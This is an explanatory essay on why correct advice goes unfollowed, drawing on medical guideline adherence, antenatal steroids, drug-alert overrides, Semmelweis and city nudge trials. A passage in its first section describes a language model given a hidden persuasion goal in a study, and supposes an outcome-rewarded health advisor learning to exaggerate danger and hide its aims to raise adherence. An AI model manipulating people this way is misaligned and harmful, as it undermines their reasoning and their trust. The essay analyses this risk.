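# The gap between correct AI advice and its adoption, and the pressure it creates toward manipulation

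## What an adoption gap is

An adoption gap is the difference between how often an advisor gives correct advice and how often someone acts on it. The advisor may be a colleague, a guideline committee, a government agency or an AI system. Medical researchers have measured such gaps for decades, and one of the clearest involves the treatment of women who go into labour too early.

The treatment is a short course of corticosteroids, hormone drugs that speed up the development of an unborn baby's lungs. Doctors first used it in 1972. By the early 1990s, a pooled analysis of 15 randomised trials had shown that it roughly halved the odds of respiratory distress syndrome, a breathing failure behind many deaths among preterm babies, and cut the odds of newborn death by about 40%. One standard course was two injections a day apart, and the treatment saved money. Yet most women who could have benefited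 did not receive it. *Effect of Corticosteroids for Fetal Maturation on Perinatal Outcomes* (1994), a statement by an expert panel convened by the US National Institutes of Health, reported that across about 500 perinatal centres, only 12–18% of women who delivered babies weighing 501 to 1,500 grams had received the drugs. Some clinicians doubted that the drugs worked or worried about complications in particular conditions. Some women had no access to prenatal care or to a suitable place to deliver.

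The recipient of advice is the person or organisation that decides whether to follow it. Here that was first the clinician and then the woman. Adherence is the share of cases in which the recipient does what the advisor recommended, fully or in part. Researchers have not settled on one definition. The studies in *Adherence to guidelines and protocols in the prehospital and emergency care setting*, a systematic review, variously measured "compliance", "deviation" and "guideline follow-up". The choice of definition can greatly change the measured rate. In *An evaluation of antenatal corticosteroid use and timing*, Souter, Combs and colleagues (2026) studied births at 12 hospitals in the north-western United States between 2017 and 2021. Of the women who delivered before 34 weeks, about 83% had received the steroids at some point, but just over 55% had received the first dose in the seven days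 before birth, which the study counted as optimal. The old gap has therefore mostly closed if a badly timed dose counts as adherence, but only about halfway if it does not.

Implementation science is the study of how practices that work come into ordinary use, or fail to. *Welcome to Implementation Science* (Eccles and Mittman, 2006), the editorial that launched the field's main journal, defined it as the scientific study of methods to promote the systematic uptake of research findings into routine practice. *Implementation research in Primary Care (Part 1)* distinguishes this from studying whether a treatment works. For example, once clinical trials have established that steroids save preterm babies, implementation researchers can study why so few mothers get them.

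### From advice to result

Advice can fail at several points before it produces a result. The recipient has to receive, notice, understand and believe it, judge that it fits the case, and have the means to act on it. Someone then has to carry it out properly and, if it calls for a lasting change, keep it up. The steroid case includes failures at several of these points. Doubts about efficacy are failures of belief, and fear of complications is a judgement about fit. Missing prenatal care makes the advice impossible to follow, even for people who believe it. A dose given three weeks too early is a failure to carry out the advice properly.

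Different writers divide this chain differently. *Improving effectiveness of clinical medicine* (Scott and Glasziou, 2012) describes a "leaky pipe" of seven steps, a scheme that goes back to Glasziou and Haynes's *The paths from research to improved health outcomes*. The clinician is responsible for the first five steps, and the patient for the last two, which are agreeing to the treatment and sticking with it. Scott and Glasziou report that average patient adherence to appropriate care is no more than 50%, so a good deal of that care is lost even after the doctor has done everything right.

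An older version has only four steps, all taken by the physician: awareness, agreement, adoption (deciding to follow the recommendation) and adherence (regularly following it). *The awareness-to-adherence model of the steps to clinical guideline compliance* (1996) tested it with questionnaires about two national vaccine recommendations, sent to 3,014 family physicians and paediatricians in nine US states. About two thirds replied.

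| Step | Acellular pertussis vaccine | Hepatitis B vaccine for all infants |
|---|---|---|
| Aware of the recommendation | 89.8% | 98.4% |
| Agrees with it | 66.5% | 70.4% |
| Has adopted it | 46.3% | 77.7% |
| Adheres to it | 35.2% | 30.1% |

In the pertussis column, roughly a quarter to a third of the remaining physicians were lost at each step after awareness. In the hepatitis B column, nearly all physicians already knew of the recommendation, so a campaign to publicise it would have informed very few more. More than three quarters had adopted it, and most of the loss came at the last step.

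Small losses add up quickly over a chain like this. Take six steps that each succeed 85% of the time, and suppose that success at one makes success at another neither more nor less likely, which is what statisticians mean by independence. The overall rate is then

0.85 × 0.85 × 0.85 × 0.85 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.85⁶ ≈ 0.38.

Recipients act on about 38% of the correct advice, although no single step looks especially bad. Perfecting one step would raise this only to 44%. For recipients to follow 80% of the advice, every step would have to succeed about 96% of the time.

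These numbers are an illustration, and the 85% is invented. *Patterns of 'leakage' in the utilisation of clinical guidelines* (Mickan, Burls and Glasziou, 2011) reviewed 11 studies covering 29 recommendations and found median adherence of 34%, with losses at each of the four steps. The closeness to 38% is a coincidence, but both figures result from moderate losses that accumulate across the steps.

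The weak part of the example is its assumption that the steps are independent. Multiplying the six rates is always valid if each is measured only among the cases that passed the earlier steps, but it can give the wrong figure if each is measured separately across all cases. If each of those separate rates is 85%, the overall rate could be as high as 85%, when the same cases fail at every step, or as low as 10%, when no case fails at more than one step. Assuming independence gives only one of the possible values in that range.

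There are reasons to expect real failures to cluster. *Audit, Feedback, and Behaviour Change* (Ivers and Foy, 2025) sets out a theory of how clinicians respond to data on their own performance. Two of its hypotheses are that professionals have finite capacity to engage with such feedback and that strong beliefs about good care shape what they do with it. If advice in general works the same way, an overloaded doctor is likely both to miss a recommendation and to lack the time to carry it out, and a sceptical doctor may read it less carefully and believe it less. Such clustering would push the overall rate above 38%.

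*Effectiveness of dissemination strategies of maternal clinical guidelines* summarises a Ugandan study by Braddick and colleagues that allows a rough check of independence. The study looked at three things birth attendants should do to prevent heavy bleeding: give a drug that contracts the womb within a minute of birth, deliver the placenta by controlled traction on the cord, and delay clamping the cord. Attendants did these 68.2%, 77.3% and 61.7% of the time. If these were independent, attendants would do all three in 32.5% of births. The observed figure was 34%, which is very close, but these are parallel parts of one procedure and so only a loose stand-in for successive steps.

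People also don't always take the steps in order. In the vaccine survey, 11% of physicians had adopted the hepatitis B recommendation without agreeing with it. The chain works best as a list of steps where advice may be lost.

### What "correct" can mean

Advice can be "correct" by at least four tests, and it can pass one while failing another.

The weakest test is whether the evidence of the time supports the advice. The NIH panel called its own statement a "snapshot in time", and later evidence can overturn such advice. Scott and Glasziou estimate that 20–30% of clinical interventions may be unnecessary or even harmful, on current evidence. A doctor who ignored a recommendation that later research overturned would have counted as part of an adoption gap, even though the decision served the patient well.

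A stronger test is whether following the advice does more good than harm on average, across the people who will actually get it. The Antenatal Corticosteroids Trial, which reported in 2015, was designed to close the adoption gap for steroids in Argentina, Guatemala, India, Kenya, Pakistan and Zambia. In randomly chosen areas, its teams supplied the drug and trained health workers to recognise and treat women at risk; the trial as a whole covered nearly 100,000 live births. The programme raised adoption. Among mothers of the smallest babies (below the fifth percentile for weight), 45% received steroids, compared with 10% in the comparison areas. But the smallest babies died about as often in both groups, and across all births the risk of newborn death was 12% higher where the programme ran (Vogel, Oladapo and colleagues, 2017, *Antenatal corticosteroids for women at risk of imminent preterm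 birth*). Only 16% of the treated women had a baby in the smallest group, so most of the drug went to pregnancies outside the target. The exact cause of the extra deaths is unknown; the trial's investigators suspected infection. Hodgins (2018), in *Antenatal Corticosteroids*, argued that promotion of the drugs in low-resource settings should stop until researchers knew more about the balance of benefit and harm.

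Nearly all of the earlier trials took place in well-equipped hospitals in richer countries, and their average result was correct for those conditions. In 2015 the World Health Organization advised giving the steroids only when staff can date the pregnancy accurately, birth is imminent, the mother shows no sign of infection, and adequate care is available for the birth and for a preterm baby. Vogel, Ramson and colleagues (2022) explain in *Updated WHO recommendations on antenatal corticosteroids and tocolytic therapy* that a later trial, ACTION-I, applied these criteria in 29 adequately equipped hospitals in five low-resource countries. The trial enrolled 2,852 women, and according to the figures in the medical journal NEJM, newborn deaths were 19.6% with the steroid and 23.5% with a placebo. The advice to give steroids when preterm birth threatens was poor for many of the places that received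 it, but with these conditions attached it was good advice in the same kind of country.

Advice that is right on average can still be wrong for a particular patient. A doctor may consult a guideline, see that it does not apply to the patient and set it aside. *Beyond the threshold* points out that a study measuring only overt adherence will count this as a failure, although the doctor used the guideline properly. Hindsight can also make a reasonable decision look wrong. In the hospitals that Souter and colleagues studied, the share of steroid-treated women who then carried their babies to term rose from 15.5% in 2017 to 22.1% in 2021. Those women turned out not to need the drug for an early birth, but their doctors could not have known that because they had only a limited ability to predict when labour would come.

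The last test is whether the advice fits what the person wants. Drugs that prevent blood clots after a heart attack lower the risk of another attack but raise the risk of serious bleeding. Two patients with identical risks might reasonably choose differently if they differ in which outcome they fear more. Scott and Glasziou recommend asking patients which aspect of a decision matters most to them. An advisor can't learn this from trial evidence, so one who never asks can be right about every probability and still recommend the wrong option.

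A raw adherence figure combines all of this, although some non-adherence is neglect and some is good judgement. The opposite error is over-reliance, which means following wrong advice. A method that only makes people more compliant will increase over-reliance along with the benefits. The 2015 trial showed that this can have very bad results even when everyone involved means well.

### Influence and the reward for results

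Raising adherence means changing what people believe or do, and some ways of doing that are more honest than others. Rational persuasion offers relevant facts and reasons that the recipient can examine, and it fails if they do not stand up to scrutiny. Manipulation bypasses or distorts the recipient's reasoning, for instance by exploiting a known bias or misrepresenting the facts, though philosophers disagree about exactly what counts as manipulation. Covert persuasion is influence whose aim or method the recipient cannot see.

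An advisor can conceal the purpose of a conversation without saying anything false. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, reports experiments in which a language model talked with people about public policy, finance or health. One condition made this kind of concealment possible by giving the model a hidden goal and instructing it not to deceive anyone or invent misinformation.

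Akbulut and colleagues also separate two kinds of harm. Process harm is the wrong done to someone's ability to think a decision through, and on their account manipulation always involves it. Outcome harm depends on whether the person ends up worse off. The distinction matters for correct advice because if an advisor frightens someone into taking a drug they need, that person may suffer no outcome harm, and anyone who looks only at outcomes will count the case as a success.

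Some AI systems are trained mainly on outcomes, through reinforcement learning. The system tries something, a person or a program gives the attempt a numerical score called the reward, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. For a chatbot, the attempt is a reply or a whole conversation. Much of the method's appeal is that nobody has to specify how to earn the reward. However, this also means training can strengthen any behaviour that raises the score, including behaviour the designers did not anticipate.

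Two developers might each train a model to advise people with high blood pressure. The first rewards advice that a panel of doctors rates as sound. The second uses an outcome reward, a training signal that depends on what happens after the advice, and rewards the model if the patient's blood pressure is lower six months later. If the patient ignores sound advice, the model still gets full reward from the first developer but usually none from the second.

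The second developer's choice is easy to defend, since the advice is meant to lower blood pressure. But measured targets can be manipulated, and Ivers and Foy describe clinicians "gaming" performance data so that a target appears to be met. An advisor scored on real blood pressure readings has less room to fake the result, but it can still improve the readings either by giving better advice or by getting more of its advice followed. It might get more advice followed by explaining the reasons clearly and helping with whatever stands in the patient's way, or by exaggerating the danger and hiding what it is trying to achieve. If both approaches produce the same readings, they earn the same reward, so learning from results alone would not lead the system to prefer the honest one.

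## Why correct medical recommendations go unfollowed

The steroid gap concerned one treatment. To measure the gap across medicine, researchers choose several hundred recommendations, identify the patients each one applies to, and read those patients' records. McGlynn, Asch and colleagues (2003), in *The Quality of Health Care Delivered to Adults in the United States*, did this for 6,712 adults in 12 metropolitan areas. Their 439 indicators, each a specific thing a clinician should do or avoid, covered 30 conditions and preventive care. Patients received 54.9% of the care experts recommended for them.

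Care varied widely around this average. People with cataracts received 78.7% of recommended care, while people with alcohol dependence received 10.5%. Clinicians met 68.6% of the indicators that involved medication but only 18.3% of those that involved counselling or education, such as advising a smoker with lung disease to quit. Only 45% of heart attack patients received beta-blockers, which slow the heart and had reduced deaths in trials. Patients missed 46.3% of the care they should have had, whereas the rate for unneeded and potentially harmful care was only 11.3%.

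The study has two notable weaknesses. The final sample was only 37% of eligible adults, and medical records are incomplete. Only 15% of elderly participants had a flu vaccination recorded in any chart, but 85% said they had received one. McGlynn and colleagues used patients' reports to fill some of these gaps, and estimated that another way of collecting data might have raised their scores by as much as 10 percentage points. Even with that increase, patients would not have received about a third of recommended care.

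*CareTrack* (Runciman, Hunt and colleagues, 2012) adapted the method for Australia and found appropriate care at 57% of 35,573 encounters. Among providers with more than 300 encounters each, the rate ranged from 32% to 86%. Some of the failures look serious. Clinicians responded appropriately at 5% of the 40 encounters where a patient's blood pressure was 180/110 or higher. Other failures are more debatable. Clinicians almost never used four recommended risk-scoring tools (1%), but *CareTrack* acknowledges that experienced practitioners may not need them. About two thirds of the encounters took place in general practices, yet none of the 69 doctors the researchers approached as general practitioners helped to review the indicators. One objection, made in a critical letter about *CareTrack*, was that a doctor who switched a patient to a guideline-approved drug would be marked as compliant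 even if the new drug gave the patient a cough. Compliance and quality are indeed different, but one such case can't explain away a gap of 43 points.

Newer measurements fall in the same range. *Guideline adherence in the management of head injury in Australian children* reports overall adherence of 59.8% in the care of children with 17 common conditions in 2012 and 2013. Hibbert, Molloy and colleagues (2024), in *The quality of care delivered to residents in long-term care in Australia*, estimated adherence at 53.2% for older people in residential care in 2021. These studies used different indicators and different patients, so their figures don't show a trend. Levine, Linder and Landon (2016) tracked outpatient care in the United States over time and found that one composite measure, recommended medical treatment, rose from 36% to 42% between 2002 and 2013, or about half a percentage point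 a year.

A far lower number also circulates. ODPHP, the US government's disease-prevention office, reports that 7.2% of adults aged 35 and over received all their high-priority preventive services in 2022, down from 8.5% in 2015. The figure is low largely because it counts only people who received every service they were due. Someone with an independent 77% chance of getting each of ten services has about a 7% chance (0.77¹⁰) of getting all ten.

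### The 17-year figure

Writers on this subject often say that research takes 17 years to reach practice. The National Academies' *Crossing the Quality Chasm* (2001), an influential report on American health care, put the lag at "about 15 to 20 years". *How Context Matters*, a primer for cancer specialists, says that it takes 17 years for just 14% of original research to reach patients.

The National Academies took their figure from a short article published in 2000 by Balas and Boren, in *Managing Clinical Knowledge for Health Care Improvement*. Balas and Boren did not follow any discovery from the laboratory to the clinic. They added together stages that separate studies had measured, and extrapolated the last one. For that stage they took nine procedures, including flu vaccination, mammography and beta-blockers after a heart attack, and divided each one's current rate of use by the years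 since a landmark trial. The average was 3.2 percentage points a year. Starting from zero, a procedure gaining ground at that pace would reach half of eligible patients in

50 ÷ 3.2 ≈ 15.6 years.

By one estimate, evidence takes at least 6.3 years to reach reviews and textbooks, and another 9.3 years to get from textbooks into practice. Adding the time it takes to publish the original research brings the total to about 17 years.

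This calculation depends heavily on the 50% threshold, which Balas and Boren themselves questioned as a mark of success, and on the assumption that use grows in a straight line from the date of one trial. The nine procedures also had little in common. Cholesterol screening had reached 65% use about 11 years after its trial, a pace that passes 50% in under nine years. Clot-dissolving drugs for heart attacks had reached 20% after about 18 years, and at that pace would need 45 years to reach 50%.

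*The answer is 17 years, what is the question* (Morris, Wooding and Grant, 2011) reviewed 23 papers on such delays and found that few were comparable. Three separate sources had arrived at 17 years, but for different intervals. Only Balas and Boren measured the time from original research to use in practice. Another source covered successive generations of research papers on newborn care, and the third gave an upper limit for the time from drug discovery to sale. One of the studies Balas and Boren drew on gave a range of 6 to 13 years for its stage, and Morris and colleagues calculated that allowing for this range would stretch the total to as many as 23 years.

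The figure is therefore a rough estimate of how long nine procedures took to reach half of the people who needed them. It does not measure how long a clinician takes to act on a recommendation or separate wasted time from time spent checking that a treatment is safe. More recent work suggests the order of magnitude is about right, at least for cancer prevention. *So what?*, a 2025 paper on the impact of implementation science, cites a study by Khan and colleagues in which five practices, including mammography and HPV vaccination, took 13 to 21 years to go from publication to implementation.

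### What stops clinicians

The best-known account of the causes is *Why Don't Physicians Follow Clinical Practice Guidelines?* (Cabana, Rand and Powe, 1999). It reviewed 76 articles, whose surveys had asked doctors about 293 possible barriers, and sorted the barriers into three groups: knowledge, attitudes and external constraints.

Doctors may fail to follow a guideline because they don't know it exists, or because they know it exists but not what is in it. The volume of research makes both likely. Balas and Boren cite an estimate that a general physician would have to examine 19 articles a day, every day of the year, to keep up with the relevant journals. Guidelines discourage routine imaging for low back pain, for example, but in one Australian study cited by Runciman and colleagues, more than a quarter of 3,533 patient visits ended in a referral for a scan or X-ray. Some of those doctors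 may not have known which symptoms justify imaging. Many doctors, however, follow guidelines they have never read. A later revision of Cabana's scheme, in *Factors affecting general practitioners' decisions about plain radiography for back pain*, allows for this by treating ignorance of a guideline as a problem only if the doctor does not already use its criteria.

Doctors' attitudes can also keep them from following a recommendation they agree with in general. They may doubt that they can carry it out, or that it will help the patient in front of them. Both doubts can arise when the recommendation is to advise patients to stop smoking. A doctor who has seen most smokers continue despite such advice may reasonably expect little from another conversation, even though a small success rate across thousands of patients would prevent many deaths. Doctors may also act out of habit, such as by leaving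 a prescription unchanged, without making a decision, when a patient's blood pressure has been slightly high for years.

External constraints keep clinicians from following advice they know and agree with. A short appointment may not leave time for counselling, and a clinic may have nobody to refer the patient to. Patients also have their own views, and someone with back pain may insist on an X-ray.

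The boundaries between these groups are blurry. Some doctors withheld warfarin, which prevents strokes in people with atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat), because they believed the bleeding it causes outweighed the benefit. Under Cabana's scheme, that could count as a problem of attitude, because the doctors disagreed with the recommendation, or of knowledge, because they were mistaken about the evidence. The distinction matters because better information might correct a mistaken belief, but it is much less likely to sway a doctor who knows the numbers and weighs a bleed he caused more heavily than a stroke he failed to prevent.

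Cabana's categories also start from the individual physician, which makes some failures hard to see. For example, Runciman and colleagues found that only 16% of surgical patients received preventive antibiotics at the recommended time, though few surgeons dispute that the timing matters. In *Fostering implementation of health services research findings into practice* (2009), Damschroder and colleagues set out the Consolidated Framework for Implementation Research, which is better suited to such problems. It groups influences from many earlier theories into five domains.

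The first domain is the practice itself. The antibiotic must be given within a narrow window before the incision, so a small delay in the operating schedule can put the dose outside that window. The second domain is the individuals involved, including an anaesthetist, a surgeon and a ward nurse, each of whom may assume that another has given the dose. The inner setting is the hospital, which may or may not have made someone responsible for giving the drug and kept it in the operating theatre. The outer setting includes regulators and insurers, who may or may not check the timing. The last domain is the implementation process, meaning whether anyone planned the change, tried it out and looked at the results.

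Both schemes are better as checklists than as explanations, because they list what might be wrong without indicating how much each factor contributes. Much of the evidence behind Cabana's review consists of doctors' own accounts of why they did not do something, and more than half of the surveys covered only one type of barrier, so they could not be used to compare it with the others. The 2026 Cochrane review *Tailored interventions to address determinants of practice* found that fitting a remedy to the barriers identified locally probably improves practice only slightly. The difficulty of telling which barriers matter most may be part of the reason.

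### Alerts that clinicians learn to ignore

Clinical decision support is software that gives clinicians recommendations or warnings while they treat a patient. In principle, it means clinicians don't have to remember a guideline, because the software shows it when it applies. The older form, which is still common, uses fixed rules. For example, if a doctor prescribes a drug that is listed as interacting with one the patient already takes, a warning appears, and the doctor must change the order or override the warning.

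*Overriding of drug safety alerts in computerized physician order entry* (van der Sijs et al., 2006) reviewed the research and found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts. The usual explanation is alert fatigue. Simple rules don't include most of what the doctor knows, so they trigger many alerts when the risk is trivial or already under control. After enough of these, clinicians stop reading closely and dismiss the important warnings along with the rest. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue in a clinical decision support system* (Ancker et al., 2017) found that the likelihood of accepting a reminder fell by about 30% with each additional reminder in the same visit.

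Someone has to review patients' charts to find out how many overrides were mistakes, because a high override rate alone doesn't show this. Nanji and colleagues did so in *Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients* (2014), which covered 157,483 alerts. Doctors overrode 52.6% of them, and reviewers who examined a sample judged 53% of the overrides appropriate. Out of every 100 alerts, doctors therefore accepted roughly 47, rightly dismissed 28 and wrongly dismissed 25. In a later study of hospital inpatients, the same group found a higher override rate, 73%, and judged about 60% of the overrides appropriate.

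The breakdown by type of alert is more revealing than the average.

| Type of alert | Overridden | Share of overrides judged appropriate | Wrongly overridden, per 100 alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient allergy | 77.4% | 92% | about 6 |
| Dose or drug choice in kidney disease | 78.0% | 12% | about 69 |

Many recorded "allergies" are old side effects, or concern drugs that the patient has since taken without trouble, so a doctor can usually dismiss those warnings safely. The kidney warnings were mostly right, but doctors overrode both types at almost exactly the same rate. Anyone who looked only at adherence would have concluded that the two had the same problem, when the allergy alerts needed fewer false alarms and the kidney alerts needed more attention from doctors. A later section covers how clinicians respond to alerts from AI systems, which can take in far more of the patient's record.

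### Semmelweis

Ignaz Semmelweis is the standard example of a man who was right when nobody believed him. The popular story is mostly true, but it leaves out how he contributed to the failure.

Semmelweis worked at the Vienna General Hospital, which had two maternity clinics, the first staffed by doctors and medical students and the second by midwives. According to his 1861 book on childbed fever, 9.9% of the mothers in the first clinic died between 1841 and 1846, compared with 3.9% in the second. In 1847 his colleague Jakob Kolletschka died after a student's knife cut him during an autopsy, and his body showed signs of disease similar to those in the dead mothers. Semmelweis concluded that doctors were carrying "cadaverous particles" from the dissecting room to the women they examined. From mid-May he made everyone wash their hands in a chlorine solution. Mortality in the first clinic fell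 from 18.3% in April to 2.2% in June, and for all of 1848 it was 1.3%, about the same as in the midwives' clinic.

Oliver Wendell Holmes suspected before Semmelweis did that doctors spread the disease. Balas and Boren recall that Holmes advocated hand washing in Boston in 1843, and that decades passed before it became universal practice. Several of Vienna's leading physicians supported Semmelweis, and two of them, Ferdinand von Hebra and Josef Skoda, publicised his results.

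Semmelweis left it to others to publicise his findings for far too long. He did not lecture on them in Vienna until 1850, a year after the hospital had declined to renew his post, and he soon left abruptly for Pest. He did not publish a full account until 1861, 14 years after the discovery. In the meantime, most doctors knew his work from short second-hand reports, which emphasised corpses as the source of the disease. Doctors at hospitals where nobody moved between autopsies and deliveries could easily decide that the finding did not apply to them. British doctors, many of whom already thought childbed fever was contagious, could decide that it was nothing new.

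Semmelweis's theory was also hard to accept. He came to hold that decaying organic matter entering the body caused every case of childbed fever. Most physicians of the time believed that the disease had many causes, and they could point to women who fell ill without any obvious exposure. He answered that in such cases the decaying matter had formed inside the woman herself. This made the theory very hard to refute but did little to make it more convincing. He also could not explain how a trace too small to see could kill, so in 1847 a sceptic could fairly object that the theory lacked a mechanism. Germ theory later explained that a tiny trace could be deadly because it contained living organisms that multiply.

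None of this justified ignoring the death rates. Critics rejected the hand washing because they did not accept the particles as the explanation. An advisor can encourage that mistake by insisting on the explanation as firmly as on the result, as Semmelweis did. His message was also painful because it implied that conscientious doctors had killed their own patients.

Semmelweis's manner made things worse, though mainly later on. In open letters of 1861 and 1862 he attacked prominent obstetricians by name, and told Friedrich Scanzoni, a professor in Würzburg, that he would be a murderer if he kept teaching students that childbed fever was epidemic. By then many of his opponents had held their positions for over a decade, so the insults cannot explain why they first rejected him. The insults probably alienated some people whom a better-written book might have won over. Semmelweis died in an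 asylum in 1865, two years before Joseph Lister published his work on antiseptic surgery.

### When the advice was wrong

Semmelweis is remembered because he turned out to be right. Doctors who resisted treatments that turned out to be useless or harmful are less famous, so any judgement about resistance that relies on famous cases will be biased against it.

In *A Decade of Reversal*, Prasad and colleagues (2013) reviewed the original articles published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* from 2001 to 2010 and identified 363 that tested a practice already in use. Of these, 146 (40%) found the practice no better than a simpler or older alternative, or worse. Another 138 (38%) supported the practice, and the rest were inconclusive.

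The share of all medical practices that are wrong could be a good deal lower than 40%, because researchers tend to test established practices they already doubt, and a leading journal has reason to prefer surprising results. But each of the 146 practices had been standard care for some patients, and in many cases those patients would have been better off with a doctor who declined to adopt it.

Millions of women took hormones after the menopause on medical advice that this would help prevent heart disease, and the advice was wrong. In 1992 the American College of Physicians advised all women to consider taking hormones to prevent disease, above all heart disease, largely because observational studies had found fewer heart attacks among women who chose to take them. By 1999 American pharmacies were filling about 90 million hormone prescriptions a year, many of them for menopausal symptoms.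 Then the Women's Health Initiative, a randomised trial, gave 16,608 women either combined hormones or a placebo. Its investigators stopped that part of the trial early, in 2002, because the treated women had more breast cancers, strokes and heart attacks, although they had fewer hip fractures. Later that year the US Preventive Services Task Force advised against routinely using the combination to prevent chronic disease. The absolute risks were small, about eight extra breast cancers for every 10,000 women treated for a year, and hormones remain a reasonable treatment for symptoms, particularly for women near the start of menopause.

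Even the indicators researchers use to measure the gap can become outdated. McGlynn and colleagues counted every heart attack patient who went without a beta-blocker as a failure of care, which was right on the evidence available at the time. But most of the trials behind that indicator predate the routine reopening of blocked arteries. In 2024, the REDUCE-AMI trial found no clear benefit from beta-blockers in 5,020 modern patients whose hearts still pumped normally. Of those assigned to a beta-blocker, 7.9% died or had another heart attack, compared with 8.3% of the others. Patients with weakened hearts still have good reason to take the drugs. But a hospital that prescribed them to every heart attack patient would have scored perfectly on the indicator while giving many of its later patients a drug that did little for them.

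Doctors' resistance delays good advice but also blocks some bad advice, and its usefulness depends on whether they resist bad advice more than good. Suppose that 80 of every 100 recommendations are good and that doctors ignore 45 of the 100 at random. On average, they will miss 36 good recommendations and avoid 9 bad ones. This leaves patients worse off unless the bad recommendations would do far more harm than the good ones do good. Doctors who could tell good recommendations from bad would do much better, and sometimes they can, as when they dismiss a false allergy warning.

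The historical record gives little reason to think that medical practice reliably follows the evidence. Morris and colleagues cite a study of heart attack treatment in which doctors widely used lidocaine, a drug meant to prevent dangerous heart rhythms, for 25 years without evidence that it worked. Experts took years to recommend clot-dissolving drugs, which did work. In the early 1990s, while most eligible women were still not given steroids for preterm birth, hormone therapy was spreading quickly on much weaker evidence.

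## Why tested policies go unadopted

Between 2015 and 2019, dozens of city departments in the United States ran randomised trials of their own letters and emails on their own residents, and then received the results. They had less reason to hesitate over the evidence than doctors, who mostly rely on studies that other people ran on other doctors' patients. An official who leaves a successful change unused may not know about the result, may not believe it, or may agree with it and still not act.

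The departments worked with the North American office of the Behavioural Insights Team, a "nudge unit". A nudge alters people's choices by presenting options differently, without removing any option or changing its cost much. In one trial, people with overdue traffic fines received either the city's usual letter or a simplified one, and the researchers counted who paid within three months. City staff helped design the new versions, and the unit tried to test only changes that the city could plausibly keep.

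DellaVigna, Kim and Linos (2024), in *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption*, followed up 73 nudge trials run by 67 departments in 30 cities. Starting in March 2021, they asked each department whether it had used any of the tested nudges since its trial, and they got answers for all 73 trials. Cities had adopted a nudge from 20 of the trials (27%), although at least one nudge had produced a statistically significant improvement in 45% of the 73.

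Before releasing their results, they asked 118 researchers, nudge-unit staff and others to predict them. The average forecast for overall adoption was 32%, close to the actual rate. The forecasters were much worse at predicting which trials would lead to adoption, according to figures in a policy brief of the same title by DellaVigna, Kim and colleagues (2024).

| Type of trial | Forecast adoption | Actual adoption |
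|---|---|---|
| Zero or negative effect | 11% | 25% |
| Positive effect, not statistically significant | 23% | 25% |
| Positive and statistically significant effect | 47% | 30% |
| New communication | 30% | 12% |
| Change to an existing communication | 41% | 67% |

Forecasters expected cities to adopt a clear success about four times as often as a failure. The actual difference was five percentage points, which could easily be due to chance. Adoption varied a little more with the size of the effect, rising from 17% in the third of trials with the smallest effects to 38% in the third with the largest. Forecasters had expected a rise from 13% to 49%, and even the observed difference was not statistically significant.

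By far the best predictor of adoption was whether the department had already been sending the letter or email before the trial. The city's size, its certification as "data-driven", and whether the staff who ran the trial still worked there were all weaker predictors. The government workers among the forecasters came closest, but they expected a gap in adoption of only 22 percentage points between existing and new communications, and the actual gap was 55.

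Departments responded weakly to evidence overall, but their response differed greatly depending on whether the communication already existed. When it did, they adopted 9 of the 10 changes that had clearly worked and 5 of the 11 that had not. When the communication was new, the published percentages imply that they adopted only 1 of the 23 that had clearly worked. The samples are small, but departments seem to have used the evidence when they were going to send something anyway.

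### Inertia or cost

Cost does not seem to explain why tested policies are adopted less often in new communications than in existing ones. An existing letter has a line in the budget and a new one does not, but DellaVigna and colleagues found that the adoption gap was nearly identical for paper and electronic messages. If printing and postage were the obstacle, the gap should have been smaller for electronic messages, because one more email costs almost nothing to send.

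The gap also doesn't seem to arise because departments with regular mailings are better run. It was just as large between trials in the same city, and it was 60 points after the researchers controlled for policy area, the seniority of the staff involved and many other factors.

The preferred explanation is organisational inertia. On this account, adoption involves two decisions. The department first decides whether to send anything, which takes organisational effort C₁, and then decides what the message should say, which takes effort C₂. Rewording a letter is easy, so C₂ is always small. If the letter goes out every year, C₁ is close to zero as well. If the letter existed only for the trial, someone has to take charge of it, schedule it and find the hours, however well the trial went. If this explanation is right, departments that don't adopt a new message should send nothing rather than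 go back to some other wording. In every such case, the department had sent nothing after the trial.

Nobody randomly assigned trials to new or existing letters, and some of the new messages may have addressed a need that had since passed. "Inertia" is also a broad label that covers both departments that forgot to adopt a change and departments that lacked the staff to do it. The email test rules out postage as the explanation, but not the cost of staff time.

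To narrow down the reasons, the researchers surveyed city staff about 25 successful but unadopted trials, along with 45 officials from other cities. They asked how much each of seven changes would help adoption. Both groups ranked prioritisation by decision-makers first, and rated stronger evidence and reminders as least helpful. One respondent said that evaluation came on top of people's regular jobs, and that unless a manager expects it, "it falls off their priority list". Employees may be quick to blame their managers, but they had little reason to play down the need for better evidence.

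If the effects had lasted, adopting every nudge with a positive result would have improved the targeted outcomes by an average of 2.70 percentage points. The cities achieved about 0.89, a third of that. Both figures are probably somewhat high, because they use the measured effect of the best-performing version in each trial without adjustment.

### Telling mayors about research

More information would not have helped the American staff much. Of the 15 who mentioned their trial's findings years later, 14 described them correctly. In Brazil, by contrast, researchers studied politicians who mostly had not seen the evidence.

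Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021), in *How Research Affects Policy*, first measured whether municipal officials wanted research findings. At conferences in 2017 and 2018, 764 officials, about half of them mayors, guessed how much an early childhood programme would raise children's cognitive skills in their own municipality. Each then received 100 lottery tickets for a trip to the United States, and could give some up to learn what a real trial had found. On average they offered 45 tickets, worth roughly $36. They offered 9% more for studies with large samples, but no more for studies from Colombia and Jamaica than for American ones.

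Officials who saw a result revised their guesses, and on average

new belief ≈ 0.68 × old belief + 0.32 × study result.

On average, someone who expected a gain of 0.4 standard deviations and then read a study that found 0.1 would move to about 0.3, but individuals varied a great deal. About 28% did not change their answer, though the scale was too coarse to show small changes, and 15% moved away from the study's result.

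A second experiment tested whether information changes policy. In late 2016, 1,818 newly elected or re-elected mayors came to a national convention. Hjort and colleagues invited a random 881 of them to a 45-minute session on letters that remind people to pay their taxes. A local presenter described trials in which such letters had raised compliance, showed an example letter, and gave out a short policy brief. About 38% of those invited attended. Between 15 and 24 months later, surveyors who did not know which mayors had been invited telephoned the municipalities. In the control group, 32% used tax reminders, and attending the session raised use by about 10 percentage points.

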